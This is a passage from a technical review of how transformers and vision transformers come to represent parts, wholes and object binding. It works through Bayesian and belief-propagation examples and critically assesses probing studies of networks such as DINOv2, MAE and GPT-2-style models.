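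Sudoku therefore provides a second case of a transformer that represents groups of tokens and uses them, in a larger network with a different training task. It is not a second case of level 2, because rows, columns and boxes are all one step above the cells. The network most clearly represented the rows, columns and boxes, which determine whether a move is allowed. Kniazev and Fijalkow point out that a human analyst would instead expect a cell-by-cell record of the board, like the one other researchers had found in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. What the network represented also depended on the task in the boards experiment, where it represented composites only when it needed them to restore a hidden part.

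## Why prediction can produce levels of parts

The network in the boards experiment came to represent root objects and composites, although training rewarded it only for restoring tokens. One explanation comes from probability theory. If hidden wholes generate the data, the best prediction of a missing piece depends on estimating which whole is present.

### A worked example

Suppose every picture shows one of two equally common wholes, A or B. A has part p on the left and part q on the right, while B has r on the left and s on the right. Each part covers one patch. The left patch is dark with probability 0.9 if it shows p and 0.2 if it shows r. The right patch is striped with probability 0.7 if it shows q and 0.1 if it shows s. A network sees a dark left patch and must predict the hidden right patch.

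Bayes' rule gives the probability that the picture shows A:

P(A | dark) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The forecast weights the two possible wholes by their probabilities:

P(striped | dark) = 0.82 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.1 ≈ 0.59

A network that ignored the visible patch would always predict 0.40. If the visible patch isn't dark, the probability of A drops to 0.11 and the forecast to 0.17. Using the visible patch lowers the average error from 0.67 to 0.57, by the error measure from the boards experiment. Training therefore favours a network that uses the patch, even though nobody labelled A or B.

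In a case this small, the network could memorise two forecasts, 0.59 after a dark patch and 0.17 otherwise, without estimating whether the whole is A or B. That becomes impractical as the number of visible tokens grows. On the boards, each of the 27 visible cells around a hidden root object can hold any of ten object tokens, so a complete table of forecasts would have 10²⁷ rows. A network that estimates the whole needs only the probability of each token under each part, and it can combine the evidence by multiplication. If the left-hand part covered two independent patches and both were dark, the odds on A would rise from 4.5:1 to about 20:1, and the forecast would rise to 0.67. Once the network has those odds, the visible patches can't improve the forecast any further.

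In this example, separating the whole A from its part p doesn't help prediction. A always contains p, and p occurs nowhere else, so identifying either one leads to the same forecasts. Separate representations become useful when one part occurs in several wholes, or when one whole can have different parts.

### Passing evidence up a tree and down again

With more levels, the same calculation repeats at each one. The standard method is an algorithm called belief propagation. Take a tree in which every symbol produces two symbols below it, and let M(a → b, c) be the probability that parent a produces the pair b, c. Evidence moves up the tree by the rule

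up(a) = Σ_{b,c} M(a → b, c) × up(b) × up(c)

Here up(a) measures how well the tokens below a position fit the symbol a. For a visible token, it is 1 for the symbol that is there and 0 for all others. For a hidden token, it is the same for every symbol. Evidence then moves down. The left-hand child b receives what its parent has learned from the rest of the tree, combined with what has come up through its sibling c:

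down(b) = Σ_{a,c} down(a) × M(a → b, c) × up(c)

At the top, down(a) is how common each whole is. Scaling the down values for a hidden token to add up to one gives the forecast. In the worked example, the upward step gives 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, and the downward step gives 0.82 for q and 0.18 for s.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that this forecast is the best possible one for data from a tree with known rules. Researchers can therefore use it as an exact benchmark. *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, for instance, uses it to calculate the lowest error any network could reach at each position of a 32-token sentence. But a trained network has to discover the rules from examples.

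### How much data a hierarchy takes

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) measured how many examples this takes. Their random hierarchy model starts from a class label and replaces it with a group of s features, as a picture of a person might consist of a face, a body and a background. It then replaces each feature with s smaller ones, and continues for L levels to give a sequence of s^L tokens. Each label or feature has m alternative groups, called synonyms, and the model picks one at every replacement. The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. No group has two possible parents, so a complete sequence determines the tree of replacements that produced it.

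In one of their settings, s is 2, L is 3, and there are eight classes and eight synonyms. A sequence then has only eight tokens, but the model can produce 16.8 million different sequences. Networks with two layers learned such tasks only after training on a large fraction of all possible sequences. For networks deeper than the tree, the number of examples needed was about

P* ≈ n_c × m^L

where n_c is the number of classes. In this setting it comes to 4,096. A fourth level would raise it to about 33,000, while the number of possible sequences would grow to 280 trillion. The need for data is thus exponential in the number of levels, but it grows only as a power of the sequence's length, in this case the cube.

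The formula follows from a counting argument. Synonyms have the same parent, so they occur equally often with each class, while groups with different parents generally don't. A learner can identify synonyms from these frequencies if it has enough examples to distinguish real differences from chance. With v symbols at each level and P examples, the relative sizes of the two are roughly

real differences: √(m v / m^L)

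chance variation: √(n_c m v / P)

They are equal when P = n_c × m^L. Cagnetta and colleagues tested the argument by choosing rules that kept the hierarchy but removed these correlations. Deep networks then did little better than chance in most settings, even after training on more than 90% of all possible sequences. To be learned, a hierarchy therefore also has to affect the frequencies of small groups of tokens.

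To find out which layer represents which level, they replaced groups in the input with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed. Layers from the second onwards were insensitive to swaps at level 1, layers from the third onwards to swaps at level 2, and so on. This is the same kind of abstraction as with the fuzzy objects on the boards. The networks needed the same amount of training data to develop it as to perform well. But the researchers changed only the inputs, not the internal representations, so they didn't directly test whether the networks used this abstraction. They also trained the networks on class labels, and none was a transformer.

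Later work removes the label and trains on the data alone. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) extends the model to predicting the last token of a sequence. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) proves that a learner can recover the hierarchy without labels by clustering. The learner groups tuples of tokens that occur in similar contexts, treats each group as one symbol of the next level, and repeats. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) also explains how networks learn such trees from local regularities.

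Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all along a sequence, improve faster on these trees than transformers do. The filter matches the way the tree combines neighbouring tokens, whereas a transformer has to learn which tokens to combine. Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi (2025) predicted and then confirmed this difference in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*.

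### A transformer that fills gaps in tree-made sequences

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to the worked example. In its data, one of four symbols at the top of a tree produces a pair of symbols, each of these produces another pair, and after four steps there are 16 tokens. The same rules apply at every level. Some pairs are much more likely than others, but each of the 16 possible pairs has only one possible parent. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to fill in one hidden token at a time.

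Because the tree branches at random, no network can always restore the right token. The researchers therefore compared the network's probabilities with those of belief propagation. The two sets of probabilities matched closely on sequences from the tree and somewhat less closely on sequences of random symbols, which hardly resemble the training data.

In a more demanding test, the researchers used "filtered" data, in which they broke up the upper levels of the tree by drawing the symbols at a chosen level separately, given only the top symbol. Tokens still formed small blocks, but the blocks no longer combined into larger ones. On these data, a network trained on the full tree was as accurate as belief propagation that wrongly assumed the full tree, and less accurate than a method with the right assumption. A network that guessed well by some other method would be unlikely to fall short by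 the same amount.

During training, the network learned the levels from the bottom up, starting with dependencies between neighbouring tokens and moving on to larger blocks. The trained network's layers had a similar order, with attention mostly between neighbours in the early layers and spread over larger blocks in the later ones. Probes on a given layer could identify a token's ancestors up to about the level that layer's attention covered, and were less accurate above it.

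Two results make it unlikely that the probes succeeded only because they were powerful enough to work out the ancestors themselves. Probes trained in the same way did better on some layers than on others. And when the researchers trained networks on filtered data, probes could identify ancestors only up to the level at which the filtering began.

The network had half as many layers as a full pass up and down the tree would seem to need. Garnier-Brun and colleagues show by construction that four layers can be enough if each embedding stores extra running totals, so that the downward calculation runs alongside the upward one. Their design needs 28 numbers per embedding, and the trained network had 128. They don't claim the trained network works in exactly this way. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) uses a similar shortcut in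 one of its proofs, removing many non-adjacent nodes of a hidden tree at once.

A layer also does not have to correspond to a level. When the researchers trained networks to name the top symbol instead of filling gaps, three layers did nearly as well as four. They leave open how the amount of data needed grows with depth in their model. Filling gaps took more data than naming the top symbol, and about 1,000 passes through the training data instead of about ten.

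The match with belief propagation is strong evidence about what the network computes overall. It is less certain whether the network uses the ancestors that the probes find, because the evidence for that comes from probes and attention patterns. The swaps in the boards experiment are better evidence of use, but that experiment had no exact probabilities to compare with the network's.

### Longer sequences and ambiguous grammars

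A tree is fairly easy to recover from 16 tokens with no ambiguity. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied much harder trees, generated by context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that replace a symbol with a string of other symbols regardless of what surrounds it. Their main grammars have seven levels, and each rule replaces one symbol with two or three. Most sequences are 200 to 350 tokens long, and their trees vary in shape. There are only three distinct tokens, so the same short stretch can have several possible parents. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a person who knew the rules might need half an hour and scratch paper to check one sequence.

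They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers to predict the next token. The transformers learned to produce sequences that mostly followed the rules, and a probe could identify most of the hidden symbols. On the hardest grammar, the probe was fully accurate for the level just above the tokens. For the level just below the root, it was 93.5% accurate on a version of the network that tracks the distance between tokens. It was 68.6% accurate on an untrained network, so much of the accuracy at that level did not depend on training.

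As in the shorter sequences, levels nearer the root became readable only in later layers and took longer to learn. In the standard GPT-2 design, the probe reached 99.5% for the lowest hidden level after 2,500 training steps, but only 68.7% for the level below the root. The latter rose to 80.5% by step 50,000.

The training task made a large difference. DeBERTa, a transformer of the same size trained to restore masked tokens, did as well as the others on the lower levels but reached only 77.5% below the root. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that a network can restore a masked token by matching patterns in the surrounding 20 or so tokens, without working out the rest of the tree. This would also explain why masked training was enough for Garnier-Brun and colleagues, whose sequences had only 16 tokens. Similarly, on the boards, composites appeared only when training hid whole root objects.

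Attention patterns in the next-token networks are consistent with the networks combining smaller groups into larger ones. Tokens at the end of one group attended strongly to the end of the neighbouring group, even after Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average effect of distance. Joining two neighbouring groups requires moving information in this way. But they also trained a network whose attention was fixed in advance to average over earlier tokens. The probe was still 93.5% accurate below the root in that network, so the levels can become readable without these attention patterns.

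Allen-Zhu and Li give no formula for how the need for data grows with depth. They trained their networks on 4.9 billion tokens with almost no repeated sequences, though training on a fixed set of 100 million tokens led to similar conclusions. They ran each training experiment only once. Their argument that the networks use the hidden levels also relies on probes and attention patterns.

### What different training tasks reward in images

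Nobody knows the rules that generate photographs, but we can still examine what a training task requires. *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes masked reconstruction as a part-to-part task, because the network has to infer one piece of an object from another. It describes contrastive learning as a part-to-whole task, and uses the term "contrastive learning" for any method that trains a network to give matching outputs for different views of one picture, including DINO's self-distillation.

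One crop of a dog photo may show its head and another its hind legs. Training pushes the network to produce matching outputs for the two crops, though they have little in common except the dog. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the main network, the encoder, describes the part in each crop, and that a small extra network, the projector, turns that description into one of the whole dog. DINO's training fits this explanation well, since its small crops cover 5 to 40% of an image and its large ones 40 to 100%.

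They compared seven image transformers of the same size. In one test, they took small images of whole objects and used the similarity of the networks' outputs to search for others of the same category. In another, they cut out patches around particular points on birds and searched for patches showing the same part. The table gives the average precision, which would be 100 if every correct match came before every wrong one.

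| Network | Training task | Whole objects | Bird parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Predict human labels | 71.3 | 35.0 |
| MoCo v3 | Match views | 40.6 | 50.8 |
| DINO | Match views | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| BEiT | Restore codes for hidden patches | 14.6 | 27.9 |
| MAE | Restore pixels of hidden patches | 15.9 | 28.5 |
| CAE | Restore codes and embeddings of hidden patches | 39.1 | 58.0 |
| iBOT | Match views and restore hidden patches | 40.2 | 49.3 |

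The network trained on labels was best at finding objects, but four of the six self-supervised networks beat it at finding parts. This makes sense, since a network can learn to predict a label such as "bird" without distinguishing wings from beaks.

The best evidence for the part-to-whole account comes from comparing the encoder with the projector. In MoCo v3, the projector's output was much worse than the encoder's at finding bird parts (28.4 against 50.8) but better at finding objects (56.0 against 40.6). DINO showed the same reversal. Developers normally discard the projector after training and keep the encoder, which is the better of the two at finding parts.

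The part-to-part account has less support. MAE, its clearest example, was worse at finding parts than the label-trained network. The patches it represented as similar often had similar colours but less often showed the same part. CAE, which was far better at finding parts, is also trained to predict the embeddings of the hidden patches. This could mean that predicting a network's own representations encourages parts more than predicting pixels does, but Zhu and colleagues compared already trained networks that also differed in training length and other settings.

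MAE looked better when a simple classifier was trained to label every pixel. On one collection of photographs, it scored 11.6 points below the label-trained network at labelling objects but only 1.0 point below at labelling their parts. iBOT was the best of the seven at labelling parts in all three collections. The paper also calls it the best at finding parts, although CAE was clearly ahead on birds.

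These tests concern kinds of part, such as wings. The researchers cut out each wing, enlarged it to fill the image and checked whether the network treated it like other wings. This is relevant to whether a network reuses parts, but the rest of the bird was missing, so the test could not show whether the network assigns a wing to a particular bird. *Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) is also about how parts relate to wholes in self-supervised training.

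### Where photographs differ from generated trees

In the artificial data, every token has exactly one parent at each level, so the parts form a tree. Photographs have no such tree, and even a drawing as simple as Palmer's triangle and rectangle can fail to form one. Without agreed rules for how parts combine, researchers can't calculate the best possible prediction for a hidden patch.

The argument from prediction also applies to hidden causes that are not objects. A low sun makes long shadows likely across the whole picture, and a kitchen makes both taps and tiles likely. Representing the sun and the kitchen can therefore help a network fill gaps, just as representing the tap can. So finding that a network represents something shared by many patches is not enough to show that it represents a whole object, such as a bicycle.

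Much of the time, the network may not need to infer any hidden cause. It can restore a patch in the middle of a brick wall by continuing the pattern of the bricks, and it can often restore a patch on the edge of a table by extending the line from both sides. DeBERTa's weakness near the root suggests that networks rely on such shortcuts whenever the nearby tokens are enough, even when the data come from a tree.

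A network can also learn the levels without being able to use them on slightly damaged data. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced about 15% of the tokens at the start of a sequence with random ones, networks trained on clean data completed it correctly only about 30% of the time. Adding errors to a tenth of the training data raised this to between 60 and 82%, depending on the kind of error.

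## Grouping image patches into objects

Binding is the grouping of image patches by the object they belong to. Researchers can test image networks for binding because people can outline the objects in photographs. Binding involves only whole objects, which are one level of the part-whole hierarchy.

### Outlines in DINO's attention

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO and reported that its attention picks out objects. DINO's networks have an extra token, the class token, which doesn't stand for any particular patch but collects information from the whole picture. During training, DINO compares the student's and teacher's outputs at this token. To keep the two networks from settling on the same output for every picture, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's output, which stops one value from dominating,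 and then sharpens the result so that the values don't all become equal.

Caron and colleagues mapped the weight that the class token gave each patch in the last layer. The maps followed the outlines of objects, although the network had trained without labels or outlines. To measure this, researchers keep the patches that receive most of the attention and compare them with an outline drawn by a person. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports scores of 45.9 out of 100 for DINO and 27.3 for a transformer trained on human labels.

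That contrast depends partly on the choice of layer. *Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the measurement at every layer of several networks. In the later layers, the maps were much worse for a label-trained network and for CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with their captions, but the differences were smaller in the early and middle layers. MAE, which learns by restoring hidden patches, produced maps about as good as DINO's.

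Outlining the main object also falls short of binding, which means grouping patches by the object they belong to. If a picture shows two dogs, a map that highlights both doesn't show which patches belong to which dog. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues report that these maps also often highlight irrelevant areas, because the class token summarises the entire image. They find the information about objects in the similarities between patches.

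### A probe for pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested pairs of patches directly. They used ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and divided each photograph into 1,369 patches. They ran the pictures through DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and picked 64 patches at random from each. They then trained a probe to judge, for every pair, whether both patches lay on the same object. (Psychologists have put the same question to people, using two dots on a picture.)

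The probe that worked best takes the embeddings x and y of two patches and calculates

p(same object) = σ( Σ_k s_k (w_k · x)(w_k · y) + b )

Each w_k is a direction the probe learns, each s_k is +1 or −1, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. The probe measures both patches along each direction, multiplies the two results and adds up the products. It uses far fewer directions than there are numbers in an embedding. Li and colleagues call the probe quadratic because it multiplies one embedding by the other, much as attention multiplies a query by a key.

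The probe that multiplies patch values was compared with a linear probe, which scores each patch separately and adds the scores. Suppose that along some direction, patches of one bicycle have the value +1 and patches of another have the value −1. Multiplying the values gives +1 for two patches of the same bicycle and −1 for a mixed pair. Adding them gives 2 for two patches of the first bicycle, −2 for two patches of the second and 0 for a mixed pair. The sum for a mixed pair is always halfway between the other two, so no single cut-off can separate mixed pairs from same-bicycle pairs.

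The quadratic probe was much more accurate than the linear one. Li and colleagues think this suggests that the network stores the information in a form that suits attention. But given the arithmetic above, a linear probe would be at a disadvantage on any network, so this comparison is weak evidence about DINOv2 in particular.

Their other comparisons are more informative:

- A restricted quadratic probe could use only the individual numbers in the embeddings, without mixing them into new directions. It was less accurate than the full one, which suggests that the information is spread over many numbers.
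- A class probe first decided what kind of thing each patch showed, such as a car or a wall, and then checked whether the kinds matched. It was also less accurate from the middle layers onwards. Such a probe has no means of separating two cars, so DINOv2 must represent more than the kind of object.
- An identity probe assigned each patch to one of a set of numbered objects and compared the numbers. Li and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to the information lost when a patch has to go into a single category. It also had a harder task to learn, because the objects in a picture have no natural numbering.

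The probe also separates overlapping deer in some pictures and links disconnected regions of one partly hidden deer. These are chosen examples, but they are cases where grouping by colour and nearness would give the wrong answer.

### Accuracy in seven networks

At its best layer, the probe reached 90.2% on the large version of DINOv2. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, however, and a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining gap that the probe closes:

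share of possible gain = (accuracy − 72.6) / (100 − 72.6)

For DINOv2-Large this is 17.6 / 27.4, or 64%. The table shows the same calculation for all seven networks that Li and colleagues tested. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

| Network | Training | Best accuracy (%) | Share of possible gain | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Mainly self-distillation | 86.7 | 51% | 1.00 |
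| DINOv2-Base | Mainly self-distillation | 87.5 | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | Mainly self-distillation | 90.2 | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | Mainly self-distillation | 88.8 | 59% | 0.77 |
| Supervised | Predict human labels | 84.2 | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 82.9 | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE | Restore pixels of hidden patches | 76.3 | 14% | 0.13 |

Even for the best network, the probe achieves less than two thirds of the possible gain. For MAE, it does little better than a baseline that ignores the picture. Its accuracy for MAE also peaks in a very early layer, before the network has had much chance to combine information from distant patches.

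The last three rows call for some caution because, in an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues assigned the same three accuracies to different networks: 84.2% to CLIP, 82.9% to MAE and 76.3% to the supervised network. They concluded then that MAE binds objects and that supervised training produces hardly any binding. They reasoned that MAE has to infer which object a patch belongs to when it restores one that sits between several objects, whereas training on a label such as "dog", which names only the main object, doesn't reward separating that object from the others.

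The conference version reports the opposite finding and argues that class labels do provide useful information about object identity. Both explanations are plausible after the fact, so neither adds much support to the findings. Later measurements, described below, agree with the conference version about MAE.

### Single objects in the middle, kinds of object later

To find out what the probe was responding to, Li and colleagues composed a deliberately difficult picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. They then applied the trained probe to DINOv2-Large layer by layer.

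In the early layers, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces, such as the red cars and the boat's red hull. By the middle layers, it mostly linked patches of the same individual car. In later layers, it increasingly linked patches across all the red cars, as though they were one object. In a simpler picture with two identical cars and a boat, by the final layer the probe assigned a same-object probability close to 1 to many pairs of patches with one patch on each car.

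Position may explain the change. Two identical patches start with embeddings that differ only in position information. Without that information, they would have the same queries, keys and values, so attention would give both the same output at every layer. A network can therefore separate identical cars only by their positions. But DINO's training rewards outputs that don't depend on where in the picture an object appears. Li and colleagues trained further probes to recover each patch's coordinates, and the probes' error rose markedly at layer 21, near the end of the network.

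This account fits the theory, but Li and colleagues did not alter the position information to see whether the cars would merge sooner. They also used very few pictures, all of them artificial.

A related analysis used four identical cars, placed so that the patch grid cut each one the same way. The embedding of each patch of car A was subtracted from that of the matching patch on cars B, C and D. The differences formed three separate clusters, one each for B, C and D, visible after the embeddings were reduced to three dimensions. All the patches of one car therefore differ from their counterparts on car A in a similar way, as they would if every patch carried a tag for its car.

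The tag could simply be the car's location. Each patch of car B is offset from the matching patch of car A by the same distance in the same direction, so a network that recorded only positions might produce similar clusters. Location may work well for grouping patches, but the tag would change if the object moved.

### Whether the network uses the grouping

These findings show that the grouping can be read from the network. Li and colleagues looked in two places for evidence that the network also uses it, starting with attention. If it does, patches should attend more to other patches of their own object in the next layer. For the two-car picture, same-object probabilities correlated positively with attention in the middle layers, with coefficients of 0.163 and 0.201. The probabilities therefore account for about 3 to 4% of the variation in attention.

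Li and colleagues say they expected a modest effect because attention has many other functions. The correlation doesn't show whether attention influences the same-object probabilities or the reverse. Nearby or similar patches could attend to each other and also receive high same-object probabilities without one causing the other.

In the second test, Li and colleagues intervened at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. The probe's directions define the part of each patch's embedding that the probe uses, which the paper calls the binding vector. They shuffled these vectors among the patches of a picture and left the rest of each embedding unchanged. Separately, they moved each vector towards the average for its true object, using outlines that people had drawn.

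They then trained two simple classifiers on the final layer, one to label the kind of object at each place and the other to separate individual objects. They also calculated DINO's training error, which is higher when the network's outputs for different crops match less well.

| Change to binding vectors | Kinds of object (%) | Individual objects (%) | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
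| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Moved halfway to object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 | not measured |
| Replaced by object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | not measured |

Shuffling all the vectors reduced accuracy on individual objects by a fifth and on kinds of object by about a ninth, as would be expected if the vectors mainly carry information about individual objects. Supplying the correct averages raised accuracy on individual objects by less than two percentage points, and full replacement slightly reduced accuracy on kinds.

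Li and colleagues retrained the classifiers after each change, so both accuracies measure how much information reaches the final layer, not how the network uses it. The training error, which rose by 9%, comes closer to testing use because it depends on the network's own output. But scrambling any part of an embedding would probably do some harm, whatever that part represents. Shuffling an equal number of other directions would provide a useful comparison.

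Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and does not demonstrate a causal link to performance on other tasks or isolate how much the signal contributes. The swaps in the boards experiment were a stricter test, because they made the network restore the other object's token. A comparable test with photographs would give a patch of one car the binding vector of the other car, then check whether the network treated the patch as part of the other car.

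*I Walk the Line* (2026) provides a possible mechanism. It finds that some attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer) in several transformers track whether a contour continues from one patch into the next. It also presents evidence that these heads help produce the binding vectors. Contour continuity also mattered when Biederman's subjects tried to name drawings with gaps.

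A network that groups patches perfectly might still not solve the binding problem as psychologists usually describe it. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish grouping patches that belong together from grouping features that belong together, such as "blue" and "circle". They point out that image transformers often attribute features to the wrong object, especially when several objects share features. A network could correctly group the patches of a circle and a square but still lose the information about which one was blue when it summarised the scene.

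### How far the grouping reaches

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026) therefore measured how the score depends on the distance between patches, in the single-author preprint *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*. Singal trained similar probes on DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, using equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs so that always giving the same answer would score 50%.

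For patches on the same object, the probability that the probe assigned to "same" fell as the distance d between them grew. A simple curve fitted the results well:

P(same | d) = a × exp(−d / λ) + c

The first term shrinks with distance at a rate set by λ, and the probability levels off at c. For DINOv3 on COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, λ was about 5.5 patches and c was about 0.43. The first term therefore drops to 37% of its initial size after 5.5 patches and to 14% after 11. The measured probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart.

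Larger objects contain more distant pairs, so Singal checked whether size was the real cause. Size made little difference once distance was held constant. For pairs six to ten patches apart in ADE20K, the probability was between 0.60 and 0.62 for objects of every size. Without that control, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. On a grid like the one Li and colleagues used, 64 patches cover about 5% of the picture, so the last group includes many objects that a person would regard as the subject of the photograph.

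These two percentages cover only pairs on the same object, so they can't be compared directly with the 90.2% for all pairs. But they do show that a model can have high overall accuracy and still group large objects poorly.

Singal argues that the decline is a property of the embeddings, because it appeared with three types of probe. But its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 in DINOv3, and all three types trained on pairs in which nearness was a useful clue, so each could have learned to rely on it. Singal leaves the cause open and suggests altering the position information next.

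Nearness explains less well why the probability levels off. Singal links the remaining probability to the objects' class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and matching the pairs for distance or object size hardly changed this. A simpler rule based on the similarity of the embeddings showed a gap of only about 5 or 6 points, so the trained probe was detecting more than general resemblance. On COCO the gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 among objects of fewer than 24 patches.

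This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the network tends to merge two red cars, but the two papers differ on where in the network this happens. In Li and colleagues' pictures, DINOv2 confused the cars most in the last layers. In Singal's measurements, the same-class gap in DINOv2 peaked at 13.5 points halfway through the network and fell to 4.0 by the end. Singal concludes that DINOv2 shifts from grouping patches by kind of object towards grouping them by nearness, almost the reverse of what Li and colleagues describe.

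Both results support the view that DINOv2 represents individual objects imperfectly and mixes them up with kinds of object, but neither is strong enough to settle the matter. Li and colleagues relied on a few composed pictures with exact duplicates. Singal averaged over ordinary photographs but tested only four layers, and calls this part of the work exploratory.

Singal also found that partly hiding an object made no difference to grouping. Scores were 8 to 10 points higher for partly hidden objects overall, but this was because those objects tended to be larger and more central. The advantage disappeared among objects of similar size.

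### What the probe can show about parts

ADE20K also contains outlines of some parts, such as the handle of a mug. Singal paired a patch on a part with a patch on its whole object. The probe linked these patches as often as it linked two patches within the whole, and far more often than it linked patches of unrelated objects. Singal concludes that the embeddings bind a part to the object it belongs to, and that they don't mark the part out as an object of its own.

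The first half of that conclusion is reasonable. If DINOv2 had represented the mug's handle and body as unrelated objects, a probe would probably have had more trouble linking handle patches to body patches.

The second half doesn't follow, because the probe learned from labels for whole objects. During training, a patch on the mug's handle and a patch on its body counted as "same", and the probe's error rose whenever it separated them. If each embedding contained one number identifying the mug and another distinguishing handle from body, the trained probe would use the first and ignore the second. It would therefore link handle and body just as readily whether or not the embeddings distinguished them.

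The result is therefore compatible with a network that represents handles in detail and with one that doesn't represent them at all. To distinguish between these possibilities, a researcher could train a second probe on part labels to separate the handle of a single mug from its body. Nesting would require both probes to succeed on the same patches, linking each handle patch to a particular handle and that handle to a particular mug.

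Li and colleagues state that they studied only whether two tokens belong to the same object. They did not examine whether the network reuses an object's structure in other contexts, which would be closer to how Biederman's theory uses parts.

### Whether self-supervision is responsible

The conference version of Li and colleagues' table suggests that self-supervised training isn't sufficient for this kind of grouping. MAE trains without labels, yet the probe achieved only 14% of the possible gain. Singal's measurements also suggest this. They score each network by the chance that a random pair of patches from the same object ranks above a random pair from different objects, so guessing would score 0.5. MAE scored 0.54 and CLIP 0.85. Singal tested only one layer of each network, so MAE might have done somewhat better at another layer.

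MAE's weakness may also be specific to this test. Its attention maps were about as good as DINO's in *Teaching Matters*, and it also did better in Zhu and colleagues' pixel-labelling test. MAE may represent where the main object is without encoding which patches belong to the same object.

Self-supervision does not appear to be necessary either. The supervised network achieved 42% of the possible gain, three times as much as MAE and slightly more than CLIP, which also learns from human descriptions, in the form of captions. The supervised network's best layer was well below the middle, at a depth of 0.39. This agrees with the finding in *Teaching Matters* that label-trained networks fall behind mainly in their later layers, and it helps explain why Caron and colleagues, who looked at the last layer, saw such a contrast between supervised training and DINO.

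The case against necessity is the weaker of the two because it depends on one supervised network and on a figure that an earlier version of the paper assigned to a different network. DINOv2's lead is also hard to attribute to self-distillation alone, because its training includes other error terms and the seven networks did not learn from the same pictures. A cleaner comparison would train the same design on the same pictures and change only the training task.

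## Parts inside objects in image models

Singal's probe linked a mug's handle to its body, but it could not show whether the network also distinguishes the two. Two further questions are whether the network represents the handles of a mug and a jug similarly, and whether it records which handle belongs to which mug. Researchers have fairly good evidence that self-supervised networks distinguish parts and represent similar parts of different objects similarly. The evidence that these networks also represent parts as belonging to whole objects is much weaker.

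### Finding parts by clustering patches

Researchers can look for parts by grouping patches with similar features, then checking whether the groups match parts that people recognise. Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, did this with DINO without further training. For each patch, they used the key from an attention step instead of the embedding, because keys were less sensitive to background clutter. In outlining the objects that several photographs had in common, keys scored 79.5 out of 100 and embeddings scored 69.2.

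Their method works on any set of two or more photographs:

1. Pool the keys of all patches from all the photographs.
2. Sort them into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each patch to the cluster with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats until they settle.
3. Find the foreground. For each cluster in each photograph, average the attention that the class token gives to the cluster's patches. A cluster counts as foreground if this average is high enough in a large enough share of the photographs.
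4. Throw away the background patches and cluster the remaining ones again, into as many clusters as the researcher wants parts.
5. Tidy the edges of the resulting regions with a standard smoothing method.

The network determines which patches resemble each other, but the researcher chooses the number of parts. The order of the steps also guarantees that every part lies within the foreground. Finding a wheel inside a bicycle this way is therefore not evidence that the network itself represents the wheel as part of the bicycle.

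To measure agreement with people, Amir and colleagues divided each bird in about 5,000 test photographs into four parts and compared these with parts people had marked. They used the adjusted Rand index, which averages 0 for random groupings and is 100 for a perfect match. With the background excluded, their method scored 19.2. An earlier method that used the features of a convolutional network scored 14.3, and one that learned from human outlines of the birds scored 21.0.

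DINO's features did nearly as well as a method that had help from people, but neither came close to matching how people divide objects into parts. Some of the gap may come from fixing the number of clusters at four, which can't exactly match a division into more than four parts.

### Whether parts recur across objects

Amir and colleagues also compared DINO with a transformer of the same design trained on the same pictures with labels. They took 50 photographs of five kinds of animal, in which people had outlined the body parts, and plotted the patches' last-layer keys on a two-dimensional map. Patches of the same body part mostly lay together on DINO's map, whichever animal they came from, whereas patches of the same animal mostly lay together on the label-trained network's map, whatever the part. The training task is the likely cause, since little else differed.

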